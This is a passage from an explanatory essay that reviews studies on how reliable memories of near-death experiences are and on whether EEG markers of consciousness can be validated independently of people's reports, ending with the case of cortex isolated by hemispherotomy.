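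The eight people who had near-death experiences rated those memories higher than any others. Memories of a coma without a near-death experience scored no higher than memories of imagined events, so coming close to death does not by itself leave a rich memory. But eight people is a very small sample, and the researchers could not fully match the memories for emotion. They asked participants to choose other events that mattered as much, but the near-death experiences were still much more emotional.

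Moore and Greyson (2017), in *Characteristics of memories for near-death experiences*, used the full questionnaire, which has a maximum score of 266, with a much larger group. Of 130 people who had written to them about coming close to death, 122 met the usual criteria for a near-death experience. The experiences had happened 34 years earlier on average.

| Memory | 122 people with a near-death experience | 8 people without one |
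|---|---|---|
| The brush with death | 212 | 186 |
| A real event from the same period | 176 | 183 |
| An imagined event from the same period | 147 | 136 |

The near-death memories scored higher on clarity, context, thoughts and strength of feeling, but not on sounds, smells and tastes. Moore and Greyson suggest that hearing, smell and taste matter less to people who felt they had left their bodies.

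Most of the imagined events were ones people had expected but that never happened, such as weddings, job offers and natural disasters. People had thought about these events without seeming to see them. A more informative comparison would be with memories of a vivid hallucination or a ketamine dream that the person now accepts was unreal. If those memories scored about as high as memories of near-death experiences, the result would show only that near-death experiences feel like perceptions.

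Thonnard and colleagues accept this interpretation and conclude that the memories are "flashbulb memories of hallucinations". A flashbulb memory is a vivid, lasting memory of the moment of learning about a shocking public event.

Cassol, Bonin and colleagues (2020), in *Near-Death Experience Memories Include More Episodic Components Than Flashbulb Memories*, compared the two kinds of memory by counting the details people gave instead of asking them to rate their memories. They interviewed 25 people about a near-death experience, an ordinary personal memory and a flashbulb memory, such as hearing about the attacks of September 11. Two raters divided each account into separate details and sorted them into those that described the event and those that did not, such as general facts and repetitions.

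| Average number of details | Near-death experience | Ordinary memory | Flashbulb memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the event | 53 | 18 | 16 |
| Other | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Share describing the event | 73% | 61% | 64% |

The near-death accounts had about three times as many details of the event. Much of this difference comes from their length, since they also had about twice as many details of the other kind. The interviewees had come forward to talk about their near-death experience, so it is unsurprising that they talked about it for longer.

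Their questionnaire ratings differed from Moore and Greyson's. The near-death experience scored about the same as the ordinary memory on every question. Many of the ordinary memories were of the birth of a child, meeting a spouse or recovering from the same emergency, so the gap in ratings may shrink when the ordinary event is equally important. People were also equally confident in all three memories, typically giving each the maximum rating.

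Cassol and colleagues argue that false memories would have affected all three kinds of memory equally. That is doubtful, because other people can correct a mistaken memory of a wedding or a news broadcast, but nobody else was there to correct a memory of meeting a dead relative.

Palmieri, Calvo and colleagues (2014), in *"Reality" of near-death-experience memories*, used hypnosis to help ten people recall near-death experiences and recorded their EEG as they did so. The theta activity during recall resembled that found with memories of real events. This is evidence about how the brain retrieves the memory, but it doesn't show that the remembered events happened, because the brain would probably store a hallucination in the same way.

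### The same people twenty years later

In the early 1980s, more than a hundred people told Greyson about their near-death experiences and filled in the questionnaire that became his 16-question scale. He began contacting them again in 2002. *Consistency of near-death experience accounts over two decades* (Greyson, 2007) reports that 72 of the 115 people not known to have died completed the scale a second time. None said they recognised it.

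The average total score was 14.6 out of 32 the first time and 14.2 the second. Greyson concluded that people do not embellish these accounts as the years pass. The averages support him. In particular, the scores for peace and joy fell slightly, which counts against the suggestion that the memories grow more pleasant.

An average can stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions. The published figures allow an estimate of how much they did. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of totals (6.97 and 7.94) and r is the correlation between them (0.83), the standard deviation of the change is

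√(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂) = √(48.6 + 63.0 − 91.9) ≈ 4.4

About a third of the participants' scores must therefore have changed by more than four points, up or down. Answers about single features were less stable than the total score. The correlation between the two answers was 0.79 for peace and 0.76 for leaving the body, but only about 0.5 for faster thoughts, unity with the universe and extrasensory perception. Some of the change is noise, which any questionnaire with three possible answers produces. Still, the study is better evidence that people remember the general character of the experience than that they remember each part of it.

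The greater limitation is that Greyson first tested these people an average of 17.7 years after their experiences. He accepts that they might have embellished their memories before then, and recommends a study that begins immediately after the experience.

### First interviews within days

Rousseau, Dams and colleagues (2023), in *Incidence of near-death experiences in patients surviving a prolonged critical illness*, came closer to that. They interviewed 126 patients at the University Hospital of Liège who had spent more than a week in intensive care, typically five days after they left it. Nineteen (15%) reported a near-death experience, though only one of them had had a cardiac arrest. When the team analysed the factors together, a tendency to become absorbed or detached in daily life (dissociation) and strong spiritual beliefs predicted a report better than any medical measurement. Either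 may make people more likely to have such an experience, to remember it, or to describe it in words that score points on the scale.

A year later the total scores had not changed significantly, but the team reached only 11 of the 19 patients, too few to detect anything but a large change. Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Phenomenological memory characteristics and impact of near-death experience in critically ill survivors*, describe the same patients' memories as still rich in visual detail and emotion.

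The Liège group's next study began earlier. Fritz, Ancion and colleagues, in *Exploring (Dis)connected Consciousness Episodes Among Unresponsive Patients in the Resuscitation Room*, set out the plan:

1. When an unresponsive patient reaches the resuscitation room, researchers attach a six-channel EEG and a sensor for oxygen in the brain.
2. They present unexpected sounds and images, and an audio-visual system keeps track of the surroundings.
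3. They interview the patient within three days of admission or waking, then again after two and six months.

The second step would let researchers check a memory against a record. Six of the first seven patients survived, and two of the six reported near-death experiences. None reported the sounds or images.

In an April 2026 interview for Nautilus' *The New Science of the Near-Death Experience* (2026), Charlotte Martial described results from 180 patients, 12 of whom had had near-death experiences. Between interviews, some patients added features to their accounts of the experience and others dropped them. For example, a patient might say nothing on waking about leaving the body, but describe it two months later. Martial said the study was not yet published, so these results are preliminary.

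She also said that the EEG was more complex in patients who later reported a near-death experience than in the other patients, or even in people who were awake. If this holds up, it will be the first recorded link between brain activity during an emergency and what the same patients later described. But there are several other possible explanations. Some drugs, including psychedelics, raise complexity, and emergency patients receive many drugs. The patients with more complex activity may also have been the ones whose brains could store a memory, while others had an experience and forgot it.

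The recording may also start too late to capture the experience. One patient from the pilot phase reached the resuscitation room an hour after an ambulance crew had treated her for severe lack of oxygen, so her experience could have been over before anyone attached an electrode. In another early patient, complexity and fast activity rose during part of a 58-minute recording. Fritz and colleagues suggest that the near-death experience may have happened then, but the recording doesn't show when it happened.

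### One patient's two accounts

*Near‐Death Experience During Emergency Ketamine Use* describes the patient who arrived after an hour, and her case shows how a total can hide changes. She was 73 and had severe lung disease. Because of a misunderstanding, the crew gave her two and a half times the usual dose of ketamine. She later described white light, a crowd of people who seemed to be relatives, and a figure who would not let her pass.

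The team interviewed her 14 and 75 days after the emergency, using a newer scale of 20 features, each scored from 0 to 4. Her total hardly moved, from 34 to 32 out of 80. But eight features changed:

| Feature | Day 14 | Day 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sense of time | 4 | 0 |
| Harmony or unity | 4 | 0 |
| Border or point of no return | 4 | 0 |
| Leaving the earthly world | 2 | 0 |
| Sudden understanding | 0 | 4 |
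| Passing through a gateway | 0 | 4 |
| Unusual sensations | 2 | 4 |
| Meeting someone | 2 | 4 |

The losses add up to 14 points and the gains to 12, so the total fell by two points despite 26 points of change. At the first interview she also described looking down at herself lying in a coffin, yet she answered "not at all" to the scale's question about whether she had felt separated from her body. At the second interview she did not mention the coffin, even when the researchers prompted her.

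She may be an unusual case. A test at the second interview showed moderate cognitive impairment, which could have affected how she understood the questions. The peace, the bright light and the sense of coming back got the top score both times. One patient cannot show how often memories change like this, but Martial's preliminary results suggest it happens to others.

### How a memory can change early and then stay the same

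Greyson found that these memories were stable and the newer Liège study found that they changed, but they measured different periods. A new memory is easier to alter, and becomes more stable as the brain consolidates it over weeks and months. If someone adds a detail such as a gateway to their account in the first two months and then tells it the same way for forty years, a researcher who starts interviewing them in year 18 will find a stable memory. According to Martial, about 98% of research on near-death experiences questions people years or decades afterwards, so most of it would miss early changes.

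The patients in the intensive-care cohort had their first interview early, and their totals did not change, which seems to count against this explanation. But a total can stay the same while individual answers change, and the woman with the ketamine overdose had a stable total too. Researchers would need to compare the patients' answers feature by feature.

The first account of a dream is usually more accurate than later ones, but this is less clear for a near-death experience. Two weeks after an emergency, a patient may still be confused, short of sleep or affected by sedatives, and may remember more when they recover. By then they may also have learnt more about what happened, or found words for something they could not describe before. A feature that first appears at two months could be a recovered memory or an addition, and the person would probably feel equally sure of it either way.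 Only the unexpected sounds and images can help to decide, and only for perceptions of the room.

### Volunteers and retelling

Most of what researchers know about these memories comes from people who offered their stories. Of the people who wrote to Moore and Greyson, 94% met the criteria for a near-death experience, compared with 15% of the intensive-care patients. Volunteering can also affect how vivid the memories look. For example, if 10% of people with near-death experiences have very vivid memories, and 5% of that group write to a researcher but only 0.1% of the others do, about 85% of the letters will describe very vivid memories.

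Moore and Greyson think this kind of selection unlikely because their participants' scores varied widely. But scores for near-death memories varied least, with a standard deviation of 24 points, compared with 44 for memories of real events and 49 for imagined ones. We would expect this if people with faint memories had not taken part, though it could also happen because many scores were close to the maximum.

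Selection also affects the evidence on accuracy. Moore and Greyson cite a survey of 107 published cases in which people described their surroundings while unconscious. The survey classed 92% as completely accurate, but independent sources had confirmed the details in only 34%. Most of the rest presumably depend on the person's own word, and a mistaken description is much less likely to be published.

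Hospital studies may miss some near-death experiences, while studies of volunteers collect the most striking ones. In *The central clinical relevance of near-death experiences in acute care contexts*, Michael, Fritz and colleagues (2025) explain that patients seldom mention these experiences because they are embarrassed or fear that doctors will think them mentally ill. They recommend reassuring patients first, without suggesting what to say, and then gently asking whether anything unusual happened.

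Retelling is another likely influence. Among the 152 volunteers in *Intensity and memory characteristics of near-death experiences* (Martial, Charland-Verville and colleagues, 2017), those with richer experiences also remembered them in more sensory detail, considered them more important, and had thought or talked about them more. People may retell an experience because it was intense, or remember it as more intense because they have retold it. When participants in *Memories of near-death experiences* (Cassol, D'Argembeau and colleagues, 2019) were asked for two memories that defined who they were, 30 of those who had been in danger chose their near-death experience, the kind of memory people recall often.

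Retelling cannot explain everything, since both Thonnard's participants and the 25 people interviewed in 2020 said they had gone over their near-death experience no more often than other important memories. But it does weaken the argument that a consistent account is likely to be accurate. Rehearsed dream reports keep repeating the first version, whether or not it was right, and the same could be true of a story that someone has told for twenty years.

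### How the scale shapes the answers

The answer options on Greyson's scale mix description with interpretation. Someone who saw a light can score one point for "unusually bright" or two for a light "clearly of mystical or other-worldly origin". A person who remembers only brightness has to decide whether the light was mystical, and a religious person may well decide differently from an atheist.

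One question also mixes the experience with later events. People who seemed to be aware of things happening elsewhere get one point, or two if someone has confirmed the facts, so their score can rise with no change in the memory. The coffin shows the opposite problem, where a feature that a patient described in her own words earned no points.

### What similarity across people shows

The likeness between near-death experiences, which people often cite when defending them as glimpses of another world, comes partly from excluding anyone who scores below the cut-off on Greyson's scale. Michael and colleagues note that the excluded experiences go largely unstudied. The typical features also depend on which group is asked. Scenes from the past were uncommon among the volunteers in the earlier Liège survey, but among the intensive-care patients they were one of the most frequent features, along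 with an altered sense of time and sharper senses.

Moody listed 15 recurring elements in *Life after Life*, but according to Greyson he also noted that no two accounts were precisely the same. Many people have since learnt the pattern from books and television. The average participant in Greyson's long study had the experience in about the mid-1960s but described it to Greyson after Moody's book appeared in 1975. Accounts written down before 1975, such as those of the Alpine climbers, are better evidence that the pattern is not simply a product of the book.

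Martial (2021), in *Near-death experiences in the public debate*, considers it too early to call the features of near-death experiences universal. Most studies come from North America and Western Europe, and some suggest that people in certain cultures seldom mention a tunnel. Children report much the same features as adults, though they mention pets more often and scenes from the past less often. The similarity could mean that the pattern does not depend on learning, but children are also suggestible, and few studies have included them.

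If some similarity remains after all these corrections, it would show that the experiences have a common cause, which could be a human brain under stress. The Liège group compared written accounts of near-death experiences with accounts of 165 drugs and found that those of ketamine were the most similar. Similarly, people in many countries sense an intruder during sleep paralysis. Two strangers' accounts would support a shared place only if they agreed on details that neither similar brains nor a common culture could supply.

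### "More real than real"

Many people say that their near-death experience was more real than ordinary life. One woman who had given birth under nitrous oxide told Moore and Greyson that it was "more real than real: absolute reality". They cite a survey of 613 people in which 96% called their experience "definitely real" and nobody called it definitely unreal.

This is strong evidence of how the experience feels in memory. It would also be evidence that the events happened if unreal events seldom felt this way. But the woman with the ketamine overdose gave the highest possible ratings for how real her experience had seemed at the time, how real she now judged it to be, and how strongly she believed it had happened as she remembered it. She gave these ratings at the second interview, when eight features of her account differed from the first.

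Moore and Greyson write that their result shows only that people recall near-death experiences as real, and does not bear on whether the experiences are objectively real.

Most dreams seem real while they last and unreal a minute after waking, whereas people remain certain for decades that their near-death experiences were real. This may be because waking up in bed shows a dreamer that the dream was false, while nothing on waking contradicts the memory of meeting a dead parent. Drugs or lack of oxygen may also produce an unusually strong sense of reality during the experience itself. Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the same questionnaire to people who had similar experiences during a laboratory faint or a planned dose of ketamine and knew the cause from the beginning.

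## Can brain recordings check reports without depending on them?

People can stay certain for decades that they had an experience nobody else could observe. A brain recording that revealed the experience as it happened would be much better evidence than their certainty. To detect an experience this way, researchers need a marker, a feature of brain activity that is present when a person is having an experience and absent otherwise.

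For a long time, researchers looked for markers of consciousness by comparing waking people with people in deep sleep or under an anaesthetic. Nilsen and colleagues count more than 200 EEG-based measures that researchers applied to such states in about 15 years. But waking people also move, hear the room and form memories, and any of these could explain a difference in the EEG. The sleepers may also have been dreaming. Both problems are smaller if researchers compare moments with and without a reported experience in the same state.

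### Awakenings from the same stage of sleep

Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017) used serial awakening in *The neural correlates of dreaming* and recorded each sleeper's brain activity with 256 electrodes. In one experiment they woke 32 people a total of 233 times. They chose these people because each had described an experience after one NREM awakening and reported none after another on the same night. In a second experiment they woke seven trained volunteers a total of 815 times.

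In N2 sleep, slow activity of 1 to 4 waves a second was weaker in the 20 seconds before people reported an experience than before they reported none. This difference appeared only at the back of the cortex, in parts of the parietal and occipital lobes that the researchers call the posterior hot zone. Slow waves could plausibly prevent experience because large groups of cells alternate between firing and silence during them, which interrupts the exchange of signals between areas. Before reports of an experience, fast activity, which usually means that cells are firing strongly, was higher in the same region and in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes.

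The team found a similar drop in slow activity before reports of experience in REM sleep. This evidence is more limited because people rarely report having had no experience in REM sleep, so the team could compare the two kinds of report within only ten people.

Siclari and colleagues found that slow activity at the back of the cortex was weaker before white reports than before reports of nothing, and did not differ detectably between white and full reports. Fast activity in frontal and parietal areas was greater before full reports than before white ones. They conclude that the back of the cortex tracks the experience, while some frontal areas may help people recall what it contained. This is good evidence that the marker does not simply track memory for content. But someone who gives a white report still remembers that something happened. If people had an experience and remembered nothing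 of it, the team would have counted it as "nothing", so the comparison can't show what the hot zone was doing during such experiences.

In the trained volunteers, fast brain activity in REM sleep also varied with what they had dreamt. Dreams with faces came with more activity near an area that responds to faces in waking, and dreams with speech came with more near an area that processes language. These differences were small, and the team tested them less strictly than its main result. If they are real, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people make up the whole dream on waking, though they could fit Dennett's hypothesis.

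### Predicting the report before the person wakes

In a third experiment, seven new volunteers slept while a computer analysed their EEG in real time. The team first measured slow and fast activity over the hot zone on an undisturbed night. On the next two nights, when slow activity was in the lowest 15% of a volunteer's range and fast activity was in the highest 15%, the computer woke them from N2 or N3 and predicted that they would report an experience. When both were at the opposite extremes, it predicted that they would report none.

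After the team removed recordings with interference, 62 awakenings remained. Predictions of "experience" from the remaining recordings were right in 33 of 36 cases, and predictions of "none" were right in 21 of 26, for an overall accuracy of 87%. The volunteers seem to have reported an experience about 38 times, so always guessing "experience" would have been right only about 61% of the time.

However, the 87% applies only to extreme moments. Under the team's limits, at least 70% of the minutes on the undisturbed night fell into neither group, and the experiment does not show how well reports could be predicted from those minutes. Slow activity was also about ten times as strong before predictions of "none" as before predictions of "experience". Because the experiment included both N2 and N3 sleep, the computer may have been partly detecting how deeply people slept, and people woken from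 deeper sleep may have more trouble remembering.

Robert Stickgold, a sleep researcher, accepted that the region is involved in dreaming but thought the team went too far in saying that it supports consciousness by itself. In The Scientist's *Scientists identify more precise neural correlates of dreaming*, he compared this to explaining how people sign their names by describing the thumb and index finger while ignoring the brain.

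### Later tests of the marker

Other researchers have had mixed results. In *The Dream Catcher experiment* (Wong, Noreika and colleagues, 2020), the people who analysed the EEG did not know what the sleepers had reported, and they found no marker of dreaming in the strength of activity at different frequencies. This failure matters because Siclari and colleagues had not analysed their data blind. Ruby (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, argues that nobody can yet tell from a recording whether a sleeper is dreaming, except in the rare case of lucid dreams.

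*EEG microstates of dreams* compares the same two kinds of report with a different analysis, but it is not independent support because 32 of its 38 participants were in Siclari's first experiment. The Lausanne study of sleepwalking and similar episodes is more useful because it found the same pattern at the back of the brain in a different condition.

The largest test so far uses the DREAM database. From its 20 studies, Wong and colleagues selected six with comparable recordings and trained a computer program to tell reports of experience from reports of none, using the last 30 seconds of recording before waking. They measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the program scores a random awakening with a reported experience higher than a random awakening with none reported. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1.

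The best AUC was 0.586 in NREM sleep and 0.700 in REM sleep. Both were better than chance, but 0.586 is too low for judging whether a particular sleeper was dreaming. The result is weaker evidence against Siclari and colleagues' findings than it looks, because Wong and colleagues could use only the three electrodes that all six studies shared, one of them at the back of the head, and they included ordinary moments as well as extreme ones. The six studies, one of which was Siclari's own, also differed in how they woke and questioned people.

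Wong and colleagues also used a program that estimates how likely each half-minute is to belong to each stage of sleep. NREM sleep looked slightly more like waking before people reported an experience than before they reported none. They suggest that NREM dreams may reflect a kind of hidden waking. Another possible explanation is that people sleep more lightly before some awakenings and therefore remember more.

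### Connected, disconnected and absent experience

A marker could also track whether people are aware of their surroundings rather than whether they are having an experience. *Disentangling Disconnection and Unconsciousness* (Casey, 2023) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. Twenty volunteers received dexmedetomidine, six received propofol and 15 slept. Researchers repeatedly called each volunteer's name and asked what they had just been experiencing. Two researchers had to agree on whether the answer described connected consciousness, disconnected consciousness or no experience. After they excluded ambiguous answers and attempts that failed to rouse the person, 606 of 704 attempts remained.

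The team had chosen one main test in advance, which was whether slow activity at the back of the head could separate disconnected experience from none. They then trained programs on the whole cortex under dexmedetomidine and tested them on propofol and sleep. The table gives the AUC for each:

| What was compared | Dexmedetomidine | Propofol and sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected experience and none, by slow activity at the back | 0.605 | 0.512 |
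| Disconnected experience and none, by trained program | 0.972 | 0.622 |
| Connected and disconnected experience, by trained program | 0.999 | 0.743 |

The programs' scores for dexmedetomidine are inflated because they come from the recordings used for training. The right-hand column shows how well the programs work on another drug and on sleep. Losing awareness of the room showed up more clearly in the recordings than losing experience altogether, and the simple version of Siclari's marker did no better than chance.

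Losing awareness of the room changed activity over much of the cortex. Going from a dream to no experience changed a smaller area. Fast activity fell relative to slow activity in two parts of the cingulate cortex, which runs along the inner surface of each hemisphere. One part is towards the back and overlaps with Siclari's hot zone, but the other is towards the front, so Casey doubts that the correlate of experience lies only at the back.

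Casey, Tanabe and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of putative signatures of consciousness using specific definitions of responsiveness*, used the same recordings to test ten measures that other researchers had proposed after comparing responsive people with unresponsive ones. None of the ten tracked experience alone. Two, permutation entropy and the spectral exponent, differed between disconnected experience and no experience under both drugs and in sleep, but they also changed when people lost awareness of their surroundings. Permutation entropy reflects how unpredictable the ups and downs of the signal are, and the spectral exponent describes how steeply the strength of the EEG falls from slow to fast frequencies.

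### A pulse, a response and a compressed record

These measures all use the brain's spontaneous activity. In 2013 Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues published a measure that tests how the brain responds to a disturbance, the perturbational complexity index. In a conscious brain, they reasoned, areas influence each other but each does something different, so a disturbance at one point should set off a widespread and varied response. In deep NREM sleep the response usually stays near that point, or spreads as one uniform wave. Researchers calculate the index in six steps:

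1. They hold a magnetic coil against the scalp and give a brief pulse, which drives an electric current through the cortex underneath. They repeat this many times.
2. They average the EEG over the repetitions and estimate how each part of the cortex responded during the next third of a second.
3. They write 1 for each place and moment where the response clearly exceeds the activity before the pulse, and 0 everywhere else. This gives a large table of zeros and ones.
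4. They compress the table with a method named after Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, which counts how many different pieces are needed to build it.
5. They divide the count by roughly what a random table of the same size, with the same share of ones, would need.
6. They compare the result with a cutoff.

The compression step works on any string of zeros and ones. Start at the left and cut off the shortest piece that has not already appeared earlier in the string, then continue from there until the string ends. Here are two strings of 16 digits, each with eight zeros and eight ones:

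- 0101010101010101 divides into 0 | 1 | 01010101010101, which is 3 pieces.
- 0110100010111001 divides into 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0101 | 1100 | 1, which is 7 pieces.

After its first two digits, the regular string only repeats what came before, so one long piece covers the rest. New combinations keep appearing in the irregular string. A brain that responds to a pulse with the same wave everywhere produces a table like the regular string, while one whose areas each respond differently produces a table more like the irregular string.

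To normalise the count, let c be the number of pieces, L the number of digits and p the share of ones. Then

index = c × log₂L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 when half the digits are ones and approaches 0 when nearly all are the same. For both strings, H is 1 and log₂16 is 4, so the results are 3 × 4 / 16 = 0.75 and 7 × 4 / 16 = 1.75. The result can exceed 1 for strings this short, but a real table has many thousands of digits and gives a result between about 0 and 1.

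In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.31 after testing 150 people, including waking people, people who reported dreams, and people who reported nothing after NREM sleep or an anaesthetic. It separated the states they counted as conscious from the others without error. They then tested patients with severe brain injuries, and nine of the 43 who showed no behavioural sign of consciousness scored above the cutoff.

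Researchers can also measure Lempel-Ziv complexity without stimulating the brain with a pulse. They turn the spontaneous EEG into zeros and ones, for example by writing 1 whenever the signal is stronger than its average, and compress the result. This is much easier to do at a bedside, but the measurement is also easier to disturb.

### Why open eyes, drugs and paralysis change the numbers

When a relaxed person closes their eyes, the alpha rhythm strengthens. A regular rhythm compresses well, so the complexity of the recording tends to fall, then rise again when the eyes open, even though the person is conscious throughout. A difference in complexity between two groups of patients could therefore reflect how many had their eyes open.

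Drugs cause larger problems. According to Chauhan and Khan, people made unresponsive by ketamine keep a perturbational complexity near the waking level, which fits the vivid dreams they report. But low doses of ketamine raise the complexity of volunteers' spontaneous EEG above the normal waking level, and few people would infer that these volunteers are more conscious than other people. High complexity may only mean that the drug has made the signal more irregular, as it may have done in the Liège patients who later reported near-death experiences.

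A marker can also work for several drugs and fail for another. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* describes brain scans of 160 men given one of four anaesthetics or a placebo. The thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, was less active in disconnected men under propofol, dexmedetomidine and sevoflurane, but not under S-ketamine.

In the hardest test, Halder and colleagues recorded six volunteers in normal waking, then awake but completely paralysed, and finally paralysed and sedated with propofol. Average Lempel-Ziv complexity was 0.84 in normal waking, 0.62 in waking paralysis and 0.55 under sedation. Much of the drop from normal waking to sedation therefore came from losing the electrical noise of the head muscles, which is fast and irregular and reaches the same electrodes as the brain's signals.

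The team then trained a program to distinguish normal waking from paralysed sedation and tested it on waking paralysis. Most of the measures separated the two training conditions almost perfectly. With Lempel-Ziv complexity, however, the program classed none of the five-second samples from waking paralysis as aware, although the volunteers were wide awake. Alpha strength did best among the main measures, with 93% correct, but six people are too few to be confident in that figure, and other anaesthetics affect alpha differently. Halder and colleagues did not test the pulse-based index.

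Surgical patients who are awake under a muscle relaxant especially need a reliable marker of consciousness, but a monitor that relies on muscle activity would miss them. According to Halder and colleagues, the commonly used commercial monitors include muscle activity in their calculations.

### The circularity argument

Better equipment and more careful comparisons could solve these measurement problems. A deeper objection applies to every marker, however good the recording. Researchers hope to use markers to detect mistaken reports, but they decide which markers work by comparing them with reports, so any consistent error in the reports will end up in the marker.

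The invented sleepers used earlier to explain report rates show how serious this is. Suppose someone discovers a perfect marker, present in every case of experience and absent in every other. Using e, s and f as before, the share of awakenings in which the marker would match the report is

e·s + (1 − e)·(1 − f)

In the group with good recall, the perfect marker matches 0.50 × 0.81 + 0.50 × 0.95 = 88% of reports. In the group with poor recall, it matches 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 48%, about as good as tossing a coin. Researchers studying the second group would discard it. If they found a marker that showed only whether the sleeper would remember something, it would match every report, and they would mistake it for a marker of consciousness.

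Casey answers that mistaken reports only add noise, so they may hide a real marker but will not create a false one. That is true if the mistakes are random. But if every sleeper has an experience, and people forget it 60% of the time when slow waves are strong and 10% of the time when they are weak, reports of no experience will be six times as common after strong slow waves. Slow waves will then look like a marker of unconsciousness although nobody was unconscious. This kind of error could realistically occur with propofol, which both impairs memory and produces slow waves.

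The pulse-based index doesn't require anyone to hear a question or move a hand. But Casarotto's team still needed people's reports to decide which recordings belonged on each side of the cutoff. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* also defines unconsciousness in its magnetic-pulse experiments as a state from which people report no experience.

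Researchers who study waking vision have tried to do without reports, for example by using pupil size to infer what a person sees. According to *Illuminating consciousness* (Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues, 2026), these experiments tend to link awareness to the back of the cortex, while those that ask for a report tend to link it to the front. This suggests that reporting involves brain activity of its own. But people may keep thinking about what they saw even when nobody asks, and researchers had to learn what changes in pupil size mean from people who could report.

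### Three replies, and how far they go

An alert person who is talking is clearly conscious, and a brain with no electrical activity after death clearly is not. Researchers can develop a measure on such cases and extend it step by step to harder ones, as Casarotto's team did to reach the nine unresponsive patients. These patients' high scores give doctors a good reason to look for hidden consciousness, because the same measure had worked in people who could describe their experiences.

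Some researchers use the same approach to study the content of dreams. Siclari and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a program on brain scans of people looking at pictures, then used it to identify some of the things that people reported seeing as they fell asleep. Nilsen and colleagues recommend this kind of work, but warn that a program may also read unconscious brain activity.

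Clear cases of consciousness and unconsciousness may differ in other ways too. Halder's program was trained on the usual comparison, between people in normal waking and under sedation, and it mostly learned to detect whether their muscles were active. Such a program needs a separate check for each kind of case beyond the clear ones, as when Halder's was tested on volunteers who were awake but paralysed.

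It also helps when several measures agree, such as a pulse, the spontaneous EEG and a scan, because an error in one then matters less. But the measures must be able to go wrong for different reasons. Lempel-Ziv complexity, gamma strength and several other measures failed for the awake volunteers because they all picked up muscle noise. Treating them as independent evidence would have made a false conclusion look certain. The disagreement in Oslo, where two complexity measures did not match the reports of sedated volunteers, is more informative, since either the measures or the reports must have been wrong in some way.

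Finally, researchers can stop counting "no report" as "no experience". Casey's team did part of this by excluding people who did not wake or gave unclear answers. Nilsen and colleagues go further and would describe a state by how closely it resembles normal waking, without calling it unconscious. This represents the evidence more honestly and removes some false labels from the data. But a marker has to be tested on cases without experience as well as cases with it. If no sleeper's report of "nothing" can count, researchers can collect signs that someone is conscious but can never establish a sign that someone is unconscious.

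Together, these replies reduce the circularity but don't remove it completely. Similarly, early thermometers improved on the sense of touch that people first used to judge them. The comparison is limited because nobody can go back and check a sleeper's forgotten experience, whereas anyone could recheck an early thermometer by feeling the water.

### Cortex that can never report

Some children with severe epilepsy have an operation called a hemispherotomy, which is about as hard a test of these replies as any real case could be. The surgeon cuts the connections between most or all of one hemisphere and the rest of the brain, but leaves the tissue in place with its blood supply. The isolated cortex receives nothing from the senses and cannot control any muscles. The child still describes experiences using the other hemisphere, so we can't learn anything about the isolated one from those reports.

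In 2025 Michele Colombo, Massimini and colleagues published EEG recordings of ten children, taken before the operation and again months or years after it. While the children were awake, the isolated cortex produced large slow waves like those of deep sleep. Its activity also weakened steeply from slow to fast frequencies, as it does in deep NREM sleep and under some anaesthetics.

People woken when slow waves are strong report fewer experiences, so extending from these clear cases gives some reason to think that this cortex has none. But these people still report many experiences. Siclari's marker depends on slow activity at the back of the cortex at a particular moment, and sleepers with slow waves elsewhere often describe dreams. A sleeping cortex is also still connected to the brainstem and thalamus and will wake up in a few hours. Similar waves may mean something different in tissue that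 has permanently lost those connections.

The two EEG findings agree, but they are not independent, because strong slow waves alone make the fall in power towards fast frequencies steeper. Researchers using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow, have found that some networks of coordinated activity survive inside a disconnected hemisphere. Such networks also persist to some extent under anaesthesia, so they do not show that the cortex is conscious. A magnetic pulse would be a better additional test because it does not rely on the senses or movement, though doctors would have to weigh the risk of triggering a seizure.

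The lack of a report from the isolated cortex is not evidence that it has no experience, because s is zero in the earlier formula and there would be no report whether experience was constant or absent. The case against experience therefore depends entirely on the cortex's resemblance to sleepers and anaesthetised patients, whose own reports of "nothing" are uncertain. It is reasonable to think that the isolated cortex probably has no experience, but less reasonable to be sure. If its slow waves were replaced for a few minutes by the faster activity that precedes dream reports, researchers would have as much reason to suspect an experience as they would in a sleeper with the same activity, but they could not check by waking it and asking.
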